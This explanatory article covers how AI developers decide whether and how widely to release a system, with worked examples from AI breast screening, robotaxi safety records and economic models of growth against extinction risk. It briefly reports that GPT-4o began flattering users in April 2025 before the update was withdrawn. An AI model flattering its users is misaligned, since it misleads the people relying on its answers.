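# Deciding whether to deploy an AI system: calculating net benefit, using judgement, and who may block a release

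## What is decided when an AI system is deployed

Deploying an AI system means making it available to the public, to selected customers or within the developer's own organisation. In most cases the company that trained the system decides whether to deploy it. Its staff measure what the system can do, add safeguards, measure again and pass the results to executives, who release the system, release a restricted version or hold it back. Governments sometimes intervene. The choice is hard because the same system can help a doctor write notes and a criminal write fraudulent emails, and the people harmed are often not the people who benefit. It is also hard because much of the evidence about harms and benefits arrives only after release.

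People disagree about how to decide whether to deploy an AI system. Some would estimate the benefits and harms in a common unit and subtract the harms from the benefits. Others think that nobody can measure, compare or foresee certain harms well enough for that, so people from several disciplines have to use their judgement. Still others would set limits before anyone weighs benefits against harms.

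### Between full release and none

A developer decides how much access to give to an AI system, as well as whether to release it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. In a fully closed release, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. In a staged release, the developer widens access over time. With hosted access, people use the system through an app or website, and with access through an application programming interface (API), their own software sends requests to it. With downloadable access, people can download the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. In a fully open release, the developer also publishes the training data and code. More open releases let outside researchers examine more of the system but give the developer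 less control over it.

The chances to stop begin well before any customer sees the system. A developer can halt training, or keep a finished model away from its own staff. Companies often put their most advanced systems to work internally first, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that outsiders know far less about those decisions than about public releases. By December 2025 nine of the twelve companies with published safety policies had written down conditions for halting a deployment, and eight had done so for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models.)

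Narrowing a release means choosing who gets access. In June 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to a limited group of trusted partners and planned a wider release in the following weeks, according to IANS's *OpenAI limits new GPT-5.6 models for select partners over US govt request* (2026). Releasing a model in stages allows time to study it. OpenAI released GPT-2, its 2019 language model, in four sizes over nine months while its staff and outside partners researched possible harms. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests beginning with a few customers on the developer's own servers, because the developer can then update or shut down every copy with little disruption if a fault turns up.

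A developer can easily reverse a deployment only while it controls the system. In April 2025, after GPT-4o began to flatter its users, OpenAI could withdraw the update within days because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers, but determined people keep copies. A plan to release a model in stages can also fail by accident. In 2022 Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later. So a risk estimate that justifies API access may not justify publishing the same model's weights, and a developer that plans only for API access still has to consider what would happen if someone stole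 them.

### Risk, benefit and baseline

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them and, where several harms could occur, to add up the products:

$$\text{expected harm} = p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + \dots$$

Here *p* is the probability of each harm and *s* is its severity, measured in deaths or money, for example. The definition also allows ways of combining them other than multiplication, and the choice affects which risks count as worse. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death. Someone who fears the second more has not made an arithmetical mistake, but is combining probability and severity in a different way.

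Risk is also defined more broadly. In ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, it means the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers opportunities as well as losses. In ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns product safety, it means only harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the product-safety sense for AI. An analyst using that narrower definition has to add benefits separately and explain why they should count against a harm at all, which is a large part of the dispute.

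Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Suppose a model would give an attacker a 4% chance of success, and filters on its answers cut that to 1%. The deployment decision concerns the 1% and any doubt about whether the filters will keep working. If the residual risk is too high, the developer can add more safeguards and reassess, halt the deployment, or recall a model already in use.

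A benefit is any improvement the deployment brings about for users, the developer or third parties. The developer's revenue and costs are poor guides to the total benefit and harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that produces intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not part of the company's costs.

Estimates of risk and benefit depend on a baseline, the situation with which the deployment is compared. Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what already exists, given other available systems and tools. In the policies that METR collected, OpenAI compared the help a model gives novice weapon-makers with the help available from 2021 tools, and Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI as its baseline. Both baselines are fixed. A developer that instead compares its model with its rivals' latest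 releases will usually find a small difference, but these differences add up. If ten successive releases each raise the yearly probability of some attack by 0.2 percentage points, the total increase is 2 points, even though no single release looks alarming.

In a cost–benefit analysis, the analyst lists the effects of a deployment relative to the baseline, estimates how likely and how large each one is, converts them into one unit, usually money, and subtracts the expected harms from the expected benefits. The analyst can use the same method to compare a public release with a limited one, or with a three-month delay.

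### Four questions in one

Arguments about whether to use such a calculation for AI tend to confuse four questions. In an invented case that helps separate them, a medical model would save an expected 500 lives a year, and criminals who misuse it would cause an expected 50 deaths.

Whether the harm can be quantified depends on the evidence, and the figure of 50 might rest on good data or on a guess. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, and that clear estimates of any kind are hard to make for discrimination and breaches of human rights. Harm can also be quantified more or less precisely. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer may report a verbal score such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a range of probabilities with a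 range of damage in euros. The format that looks most exact is not always the most informative, since a single score can hide how uncertain its parts are.

Whether the harm may be subtracted from the benefit is a question about values. Suppose everyone accepts the estimates that a model would save 500 lives and cause 50 deaths. Subtraction gives 450 lives saved, but the 50 victims may never have used the model or agreed to the trade, and a more accurate estimate of the deaths would not settle whether saving other people justifies them. The question is harder when the harms differ in kind. AI can cause financial loss, physical injury, a decline in public trust and violations of rights, and these may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all.

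A decision-maker can also agree that the sum comes to 450 without basing the decision on it alone, because it includes only the effects that the analysts thought of and could estimate. They might treat the figure as one piece of evidence among several, or require a positive figure but reserve the right to refuse deployment anyway.

Deploying an AI system also requires deciding who has the final say. The developer knows the system best, but Solaiman observes that one organisation rarely has all the expertise needed to understand its wider effects. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, rather than developers, should administer tiers of access. Governments already have influence without such a scheme. OpenAI restricted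 GPT-5.6 at the request of President Donald Trump's administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Whether a regulator or a company has the final say, it can still choose whether to net benefits against harms.

The most common confusion is between quantifying harms and netting them against benefits. Ordinary safety regulation keeps the two separate. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and engineers use detailed calculations to show that a design meets it. Officials may well have considered the value of flying when they chose that figure, but once it is in force, a manufacturer whose aircraft would crash too often cannot get approval by showing how many passengers would enjoy cheaper flights. A person can take the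 same view of AI, estimating the 50 deaths as carefully as possible and comparing them with a limit, but never subtracting them from the 500.

Risk managers also have an intermediate principle, which they call "globally at least equivalent", under which they may accept a risk if they have reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. Profit and convenience cannot make up for the added risk.

### Net, judge, or set limits first

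Defenders of netting start from the harm of not deploying. If the medical model is withheld for a year, 500 people die who would have been saved, and a committee that looks only at the 50 has made a trade without noticing. Writing the trade as a sum forces the committee to state how much of one thing it would give up for another, and lets critics check the figures. If a harm is hard to estimate, the analyst should enter a wide range and see whether the answer changes. Netting is weakest when nobody can estimate a harm, because the harm then tends to enter the sum as zero or as whatever value the analyst happened to pick.

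People who prefer qualitative judgement reply that with AI those badly measured harms may be the ones that matter most. They would put all the evidence, numbers included, before people from several disciplines and ask for a reasoned decision. Solaiman, for example, wrote in 2023 that responsible release "urgently requires multidisciplinary guidance". But two panels may reach opposite answers on the same evidence, and a panel appointed by the company may find reasons for what the company wants. Structured judgement, with fixed questions, named reviewers and written reasons, is meant to make that harder. Defenders of netting will still object that a panel which declares that the benefits outweigh the risks has used an exchange rate between them that nobody else can inspect.

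The remaining position is to set limits first and weigh benefits against harms only within them. Safety engineers have long done this under a principle called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". It treats some risks as intolerable whatever the benefit and others as low enough to accept as they are, and it requires the operator to reduce those in between as far as is reasonably practicable. For AI, the corresponding tool is a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. With limits set in advance, deciders do not have to put a value on a catastrophe each time. But this shifts the argument to who chose the limit and why they set it there, and a limit strict enough to rule out every conceivable disaster might also rule out most useful systems.

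### Effects that nobody aimed at

All three positions need someone to foresee the effects of a deployment, at least roughly. An unintended consequence is an effect the deciders did not aim at, whether or not they could have foreseen it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of why people miss such effects in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), which gives five reasons.

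Merton's first source of unanticipated consequences is ignorance. People lack the relevant knowledge, sometimes because nobody has it and sometimes because they must act before they could gather it. The second is error, as when people repeat out of habit what worked before, although circumstances have changed. The third is the "imperious immediacy of interest", where people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider its other effects. The fourth is basic values, because someone who feels bound to act in a certain way may not ask what will follow. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, whose demands for hard work and thrift produced wealth that then undermined its asceticism. The fifth is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that fails to come true because it changes how people behave.

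These causes have counterparts in AI. No tester can try every use of a general-purpose model, and safeguards that held for the last model may not hold for the next. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and some organisations publish everything because they were founded on openness. Better estimates help only with ignorance and certain errors. Where commercial interest or principle keeps people from looking, the knowledge may be easy to obtain, and a reviewer with different interests is more likely to help than a better calculation. Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen effects are bad. Users find good uses for a model that its makers never thought of, so ignorance distorts the estimate of benefits too.

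The British scholar David Collingridge added the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new enough to control, people know too little about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this happens because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and groups form with an interest in keeping it. Dropping an AI model before release wastes little beyond the developer's investment, but the evidence against the model is thin. Two years later the evidence may be good, but hospitals may have rebuilt their record-keeping around the model and software firms may have built products on it.

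Collingridge advised keeping options open, preferring technologies that tolerate mistakes, and making decisions corrigible, meaning that people can detect an error and correct it easily. Hosted access and staged release fit that advice fairly well, since the developer learns something while withdrawal is still easy. Publishing weights fits it badly because nobody can undo the decision, even on the first day, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence beforehand. Staged release still faces the dilemma, however. Giving a model to a few trusted partners reveals little about what millions of strangers, some of them malicious, will do with it. A wide release would reveal more, but it would also make people depend on the model, and so make it harder to withdraw.

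## How a net benefit calculation works

A net benefit calculation puts a cost–benefit analysis into a single formula, which is the same whether the system reads X-rays or writes software. It scores every option against one baseline, usually a world in which nobody deploys the system, with all effects in a common unit and less weight on those in later years. The expected net benefit (ENB) of option *a* is

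$$\text{ENB}(a) = \sum_i p_i(a) \sum_t \frac{B_{i,t} - H_{i,t}}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here *p* is the probability of outcome *i* if the decision-maker chooses option *a*, *B* and *H* are the benefits and harms of that outcome in year *t* relative to the baseline, and *r* is the yearly discount rate. The baseline scores zero. The rule is to choose the option with the highest score, or to withhold the system if every score is negative.

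Suppose a public release of the invented medical model would save 500 lives a year but carry a 10% chance each year of a criminal campaign that kills 500 people, or 50 expected deaths a year. Releasing the model only to hospitals would lower the number of lives saved to 400 a year, but also lower the chance of the campaign to 1%.

| Option | Lives saved per year | Expected deaths from misuse | Net lives saved |
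|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Hospitals only | 400 | 5 | 395 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Public release scores higher by 55 lives. If the chances of the campaign are three times as high, at 30% for public release and 3% for hospital-only release, public release scores 350 and hospital-only release scores 385. An analyst who had compared public release only with no release would have approved public release in both cases. The order changes when the chance of misuse under public release reaches about 22%, so the decision-maker can choose without an exact probability if they have good reason, from outside the calculation, to think it is above or below 22%.

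Discounting matters most for options that involve waiting. Economists discount money because people prefer to have it sooner and invested money grows, but they disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to lives. At 3% a year, a benefit ten years away counts for 74% of its value and one a hundred years away for about 5%. Suppose that delaying the medical model by a year would let its developer halve the deaths from misuse. The delay gives up 450 net lives in the first year and saves 25 in each later year. Without discounting, the later savings take 18 years to make up for the first-year loss, and at 3% they take about 26. If a newer model will replace this one in three years, the delay looks like a net loss, unless the new safeguards also work on the successor. The analyst has to decide whether to count the lives they would save there.

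### Putting deaths and money in one unit

The table needed no prices because it compared lives with lives, but a calculation needs them when an option costs money. Governments usually convert deaths into money with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American agencies use about that figure or more. An agency using $10 million would approve a $300 million safeguard if it prevented more than 30 expected deaths.

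The $10 million figure describes small risks spread over many people. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person, or a price at which someone would agree to die. Analysts have to extrapolate when the risk is large. Multiplying $10 million by a 1% risk of death implies that an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid that risk, which is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. That may be right, since the payment protects decades of life, but the $10 million is based on everyday choices about much smaller risks.

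Income also affects the figure, because richer people can pay more for safety. Estimates for Europe are about half as high as for the United States. Applying local values to a worldwide release would count a death in a poor country for less than one in a rich country, which most people would find hard to defend. A single worldwide value avoids this problem but doesn't reflect what each population would pay.

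Some analysts count years of life instead of deaths. If a 40-year-old has 40 years left, valuing their life at $10 million values each year at $250,000. A child's death then counts for more than an 80-year-old's, instead of counting equally. Switching units could therefore reverse the ranking of a medical system that mostly helps the old and a consumer product that mostly endangers the young.

### Medical screening

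Screening is the friendliest case for netting. The same patients stand to gain and to lose, doctors can count both kinds of result, and the exchange rate between them comes from a choice that doctors make anyway. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the standard method, decision curve analysis, in 2006. It compares tests or prediction models by the formula

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

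where *n* is the number of patients, *TP* the number of true positives (sick patients whom the test catches) and *FP* the number of false positives (healthy patients whom it flags). The threshold probability *p* is, in the words of *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, "the minimum probability of disease at which further intervention would be warranted".

The fraction at the end is the exchange rate between false positives and true positives. Suppose a doctor would order a biopsy for any patient whose chance of cancer is at least 10%. At exactly 10% the doctor is indifferent, so the benefit of a one-in-ten chance of catching a cancer must equal the harm of a nine-in-ten chance of a needless biopsy. Catching one cancer therefore makes up for nine needless biopsies, and each false positive counts for one ninth of a true positive. A doctor who would wait for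 a 20% chance is treating four needless biopsies as equal to one cancer caught.

In an invented example with 1,000 patients, an AI tool (A) finds 80 cases and raises 180 false alarms, while current practice (B) finds 70 cases and raises 90 false alarms. Which one has the higher net benefit depends on the threshold.

| Threshold *p* | Weight of a false alarm | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
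|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 0.035 | 0.048 |

A score of 0.060 is equivalent to finding 60 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Tool A finds ten more cases than tool B but raises 90 more false alarms, so the two score the same when nine false alarms do as much harm as finding one case does good. A hospital that follows suspicious results with a harmless blood test should prefer A, and one that follows them with surgery should probably prefer B, a difference that better data on the tools would not remove.

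The table holds the counts fixed, which suits a test with a yes-or-no result. Many AI models instead give each patient a probability. *Decision curve analysis* explains that the threshold then also determines who counts as positive, so the analyst must recount the true and false positives at every threshold. Plotting net benefit against the threshold gives the decision curve. The analyst also plots two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one, because a model that cannot beat both is not worth using at that threshold, however accurate it is.

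A large trial in Sweden presented an easier choice than the invented example. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. In interim results, the AI had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

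*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) reports that screening with AI found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, while screening without it found 262 among 52,872. That is about 1.4 more per 1,000 women, with almost no difference in false alarms. The exchange rate therefore hardly matters, and doctors should prefer the AI however much weight they give to false alarms.

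The formula still counts every detected cancer as one full unit of benefit, even though some cancers grow so slowly that finding them helps nobody. This is why the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. If screening catches dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a drop of 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI was not worse by more than 20%, but they did not prove that it reduces interval cancers. The trial also covered only one country, one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so a hospital elsewhere would have to assume that the result applies there.

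In a second study, the exchange rate does matter. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with human readers on about 116,000 past cases. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, and the first human reader found 7.54. But the AI would have recalled 6.5% of the women for further tests, against 5.5% for the first reader. On those rounded rates, each additional cancer came with between four and five additional false alarms, so the AI has the higher net benefit for anyone whose threshold is below about 18%. Most people would probably accept that trade for a recall that leads to another scan, but they would be making a judgement that the Swedish result did not require.

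### Driverless cars

With driverless cars the unit is still simple, deaths and injuries on the road, but the cars may harm different people from those human drivers would have harmed. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry proposed that, to be licensed, automated driving should at least be expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a "positive balance of risks". Under this test, if the balance is positive, risks that engineers cannot remove are no reason to keep the cars off the road.

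The commission accepted net benefit calculations only for some decisions. The same rules put the protection of individuals ahead of all other utilitarian considerations and forbid offsetting one victim against another when a crash is unavoidable. They also say that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. So the regulator may add up deaths when it decides whether to license a type of car, but the car's software may not select victims by comparing their lives. The two rules are compatible because a licensing decision changes everyone's risk before anybody knows who will be hit.

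The test sets a minimum, and a regulator still has to decide how far a system must exceed it before release. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. It made the comparison across hundreds of possible futures with different rates of adoption and improvement. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all of them, and in some, waiting led to more than half a million additional American deaths over the long run. This is because even slightly safer cars prevent deaths during the period when they would otherwise be held back, and having them on the road gives engineers experience that makes later versions safer.

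The result depends heavily on that second assumption, because early deployment has less to offer if developers can learn nearly as much from simulation and test tracks. Public reaction also matters. Roughly 37,000 Americans died on the roads in 2016. If every car were automated and deaths fell by 10%, more than 33,000 people would still die each year, and the public might not wait for the next software version.

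The cars on the road today have done much better than 10%. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025. They had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same miles in the same areas, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo makes the comparison itself, but it has to report crashes to the federal regulator, so outsiders can check much of it. Deaths are too rare to compare yet. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so one or two deaths more or fewer would greatly change the result.

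The result also depends on the baseline. "Human drivers" includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Someone who never drives in that state might reasonably compare the robotaxi with a sober, attentive driver in a new car with automatic braking, and the robotaxi's advantage would then be smaller. But for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, the ordinary mix of drivers is the right comparison, because robotaxis would replace those drivers.

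The strongest objection to the positive balance is that a total doesn't show who was saved and who was harmed. If automated driving cuts a city's road deaths from 100 to 60, it may have saved 40 people without harming anyone new, or it may have saved 70 and killed 30 who would have been safe with human drivers. The net reduction is 40 in both cases, even if those 30 are mainly cyclists, or people in wheelchairs whom the software fails to recognise.

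A related worry is that AI systems can fail in new ways. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Few human drivers would have done that. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors later gave up the business. In late 2025 Waymo had to recall its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A software fault is present in every car that runs the software, so past crash rates are a less reliable guide to next year's than they are for human drivers. Shared software also makes repair quicker, since one update can correct the whole fleet.

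None of this outweighs a 90% reduction. Someone who rejected the cars because of the Cruise crash would have to explain why the many people injured by human drivers matter less. But these concerns do mean a regulator should break the total down by type of victim and crash, and make the company fix the categories with bad results even when the total is good.

### Economic growth against extinction

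The common unit is most disputed when the benefit is wealth and the harm is human extinction. Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the standard tools of economics to this case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* for as long as it runs, but carries a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. To simplify the mathematics, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then live at the new level of consumption permanently.

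Let *u(c)* be utility, the value of a year lived at consumption *c*, with death set at zero. If consumption starts at 1, it ends at *e* to the power *gT*, and the chance of surviving to enjoy it is *e* to the power −δ*T*. Expected welfare is therefore proportional to

$$e^{-\delta T}\, u\!\left(e^{gT}\right)$$

Population and discounting multiply the whole expression by a constant and so do not affect the best *T*. Running the AI a little longer costs δ × *u(c)*, the chance of losing everything times what there is to lose. It gains *g* × *c* × *u′(c)*, the extra consumption times the value of a little more consumption. People should go on until the cost has risen to equal the gain, which happens when

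$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so Jones starts the left side at 6. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises. With growth of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the right side is 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

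How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, utility is logarithmic, and the value of a year of life is 6 plus the logarithm of consumption. To reach 10, the logarithm must rise by 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. At 10% a year that takes 40 years, and humanity has a 67% chance of surviving them. With a coefficient of 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of its starting level. This reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes about 4.5 years, with a 96% chance of survival.

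People who agree on every fact about the AI could disagree about whether to accept a 33% or a 4% chance of extinction, because of one number that describes how they value wealth. The yearly risk matters just as much. Above about 1.7% a year, the AI should never run, whatever the coefficient. At 2%, for example, the right side falls to 5, below the starting value of 6. Jones calls the 1% and 2% "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works. Nobody could measure the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

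Jones also built a version in which growth takes time and society faces a single chance of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, the economy grows at 2% a year. The table shows the largest one-off risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

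For people with a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little additional risk, because utility has a ceiling and they are already fairly close to it. But if the AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to more than a quarter. Extra wealth is worth less the more people already have, but Jones points out that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", namely chances of dying, so one offsets the other directly. Whether to deploy such a system therefore depends largely on whether it would cure diseases.

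This result depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. In both cases, any one person has a 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse because it also prevents everything that would have come later. Jones accepts that this view could lead to more cautious limits. The calculation also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

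### Replies and extensions

Later work changed nearly every part of Jones's calculation, and the answers spread out further. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept to raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, with a discount rate of 3%. With a risk aversion of 1 the planner would accept about 45%. At 1.5, their preferred kind of value, the answer is about 0.28%, and at 2 about 0.001%. (Their text prints the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table gives 0.0028 as a probability.)

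Jones's planner with a risk aversion of 2 would accept 4.9%, thousands of times as much. The different growth rates cannot explain a gap that large, which comes mostly from where each model sets zero utility. Jones chose the scale so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, to match what Americans pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence, and their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. This makes a year of life worth roughly 430 years of consumption at a risk aversion of 1.5, and about 47,000 years at 2. What people pay for safety when they buy a car implies a far lower value. Defenders could answer that car purchases are a poor guide to extinction, but then the model needs some other evidence for its scale.

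The discount rate has an equally strange effect. The planner who refuses a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took control. At 3% a year, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of the total value of the future, so losing it counts the same as a 0.28% risk of losing everything now. Anyone who finds accepting the later extinction monstrous has a reason to distrust the discount rate, and therefore the refusal of the 0.28% risk.

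The philosopher Nick Bostrom drops consumption and counts years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now, with about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligent AI could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

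where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once. The condition holds for any *x* below about 97%. If the AI added only 20 years of life, the break-even point would fall to 33%. Bostrom likens the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, since people who refuse it will die anyway.

Breaking even on average life expectancy is a weak reason to act, however. At a risk of 97%, everyone would almost certainly die at once, and the average stays up only because people would live so long in the unlikely case that they survived. Someone who values the next 40 years more than the thousand after them would refuse that risk. Bostrom's extensions allow for this kind of preference, and for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay in these extensions is usually a few years at most, but it is longer when the initial risk is high and safety improves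 slowly, or when the future is discounted at 3%. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. Including them could reverse the answer, because delay harms people alive today, while extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who might come after.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that models like Jones's treat a world that stops developing technology as perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, stopping development leaves people exposed to them year after year, while growth can bring protective inventions and make societies rich enough to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the rate of growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero. Below that rate, there is no trade-off, because faster growth both raises consumption and lowers risk. This supports developing technology in general more than deploying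 any one AI system, which might still add more danger than it removes.

Jones went on to ask how much society should spend on making AI safer if someone is going to build it anyway. In the simplest form of the 2025 model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a remaining life in years of consumption. Cautious guesses for the three give

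$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 180 = 0.018$$

or nearly 2% of national income a year. With Jones's central assumptions, which include a 1% risk over a decade, half of it avoidable, the full model gives 15.8%. These figures put no value on future generations. Jones compares them with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

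Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, compared the value of life in that calculation with what governments actually pay to prevent extinction. Her example in *Existential AI risk* (2025) was spending on asteroid defence. The United States spent at most about $3 billion to halve a risk of around 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. People may not think extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, they may be unable to grasp such small probabilities, or each country may hope that another will pay. Only the first explanation would be a reason to use a lower value. The other two would make the low spending a mistake, and a calculation based on it would repeat that mistake.

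All these models assume a planner who acts for everyone. Growiec and Prettner suspect that a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks will make the real choice. Competition can distort the decision even without such people. In the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build human-level AI once the market is large enough, even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. A correct calculation showing that nobody should proceed would therefore not be enough to stop them.

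In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI developer that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. If development proceeds at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes the normal pace of development, the chance can fall to 8%. Customers then lose all the value of the services they would have received over the first two years, and 13% of the value over the full five years. Gan reports the risk and the lost services side by side and leaves out the last step of the calculation, which would convert one into the other. Most readers will know which outcome they prefer without that step, and those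 who disagree can see exactly what they disagree about. But they would need some way to convert one into the other if lowering the risk from 8% to 7% meant losing another 13% of the services.

### When netting works

Netting benefits against harms is safest when the answer does not depend on the exchange rate between them, as in the Swedish trial, where one option was better or no worse on nearly every measure. When the answer does depend on the rate, the analyst can report the break-even point, such as four or five false alarms per cancer, and ask whether the people affected would accept it. If every rate they could seriously defend falls on the same side of that point, the calculation is enough to decide. In Jones's model, defensible values of a single coefficient give answers ranging from 4.5 to 40 years, so the calculation mostly shows what people would have to believe to accept each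 answer.

Expected value is also a better guide when the decision repeats. A health service that screens 100,000 women will see roughly the expected number of cancers and false alarms, so the average describes what will happen. If everyone's life depends on a single gamble, nobody will experience the average result. Some people will still want to maximise expected value in that case, but they need an argument that doesn't rely on results averaging out over many cases.

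Errors must also be easy to correct. If Waymo's estimate is wrong this year, the company can find out from next year's crashes and correct it, provided that someone is counting the crashes and has the authority to withdraw the cars. The estimates need to be based on evidence, and the people who bear the harm need to share in the benefit or have some other reason to accept the harm.

A hospital choosing software to read X-rays can often meet all these conditions. A developer releasing a general-purpose model can meet them for part of the decision, such as the time the model saves its users and the harm its routine mistakes cause. The developer can calculate the net benefit of those effects and report the rest separately, as Gan does, and state which harms the total leaves out.

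## Estimating the probability and size of AI harms

Jones could assume the extinction risks in his model, but anyone deciding whether to release a real system needs probabilities based on some evidence. Analysts can count missed cancers and car crashes, but they can't count crimes that a new model might make easier or catastrophes that have never happened. For these harms, they break the harm into smaller parts, measure what they can and ask experts about the rest.

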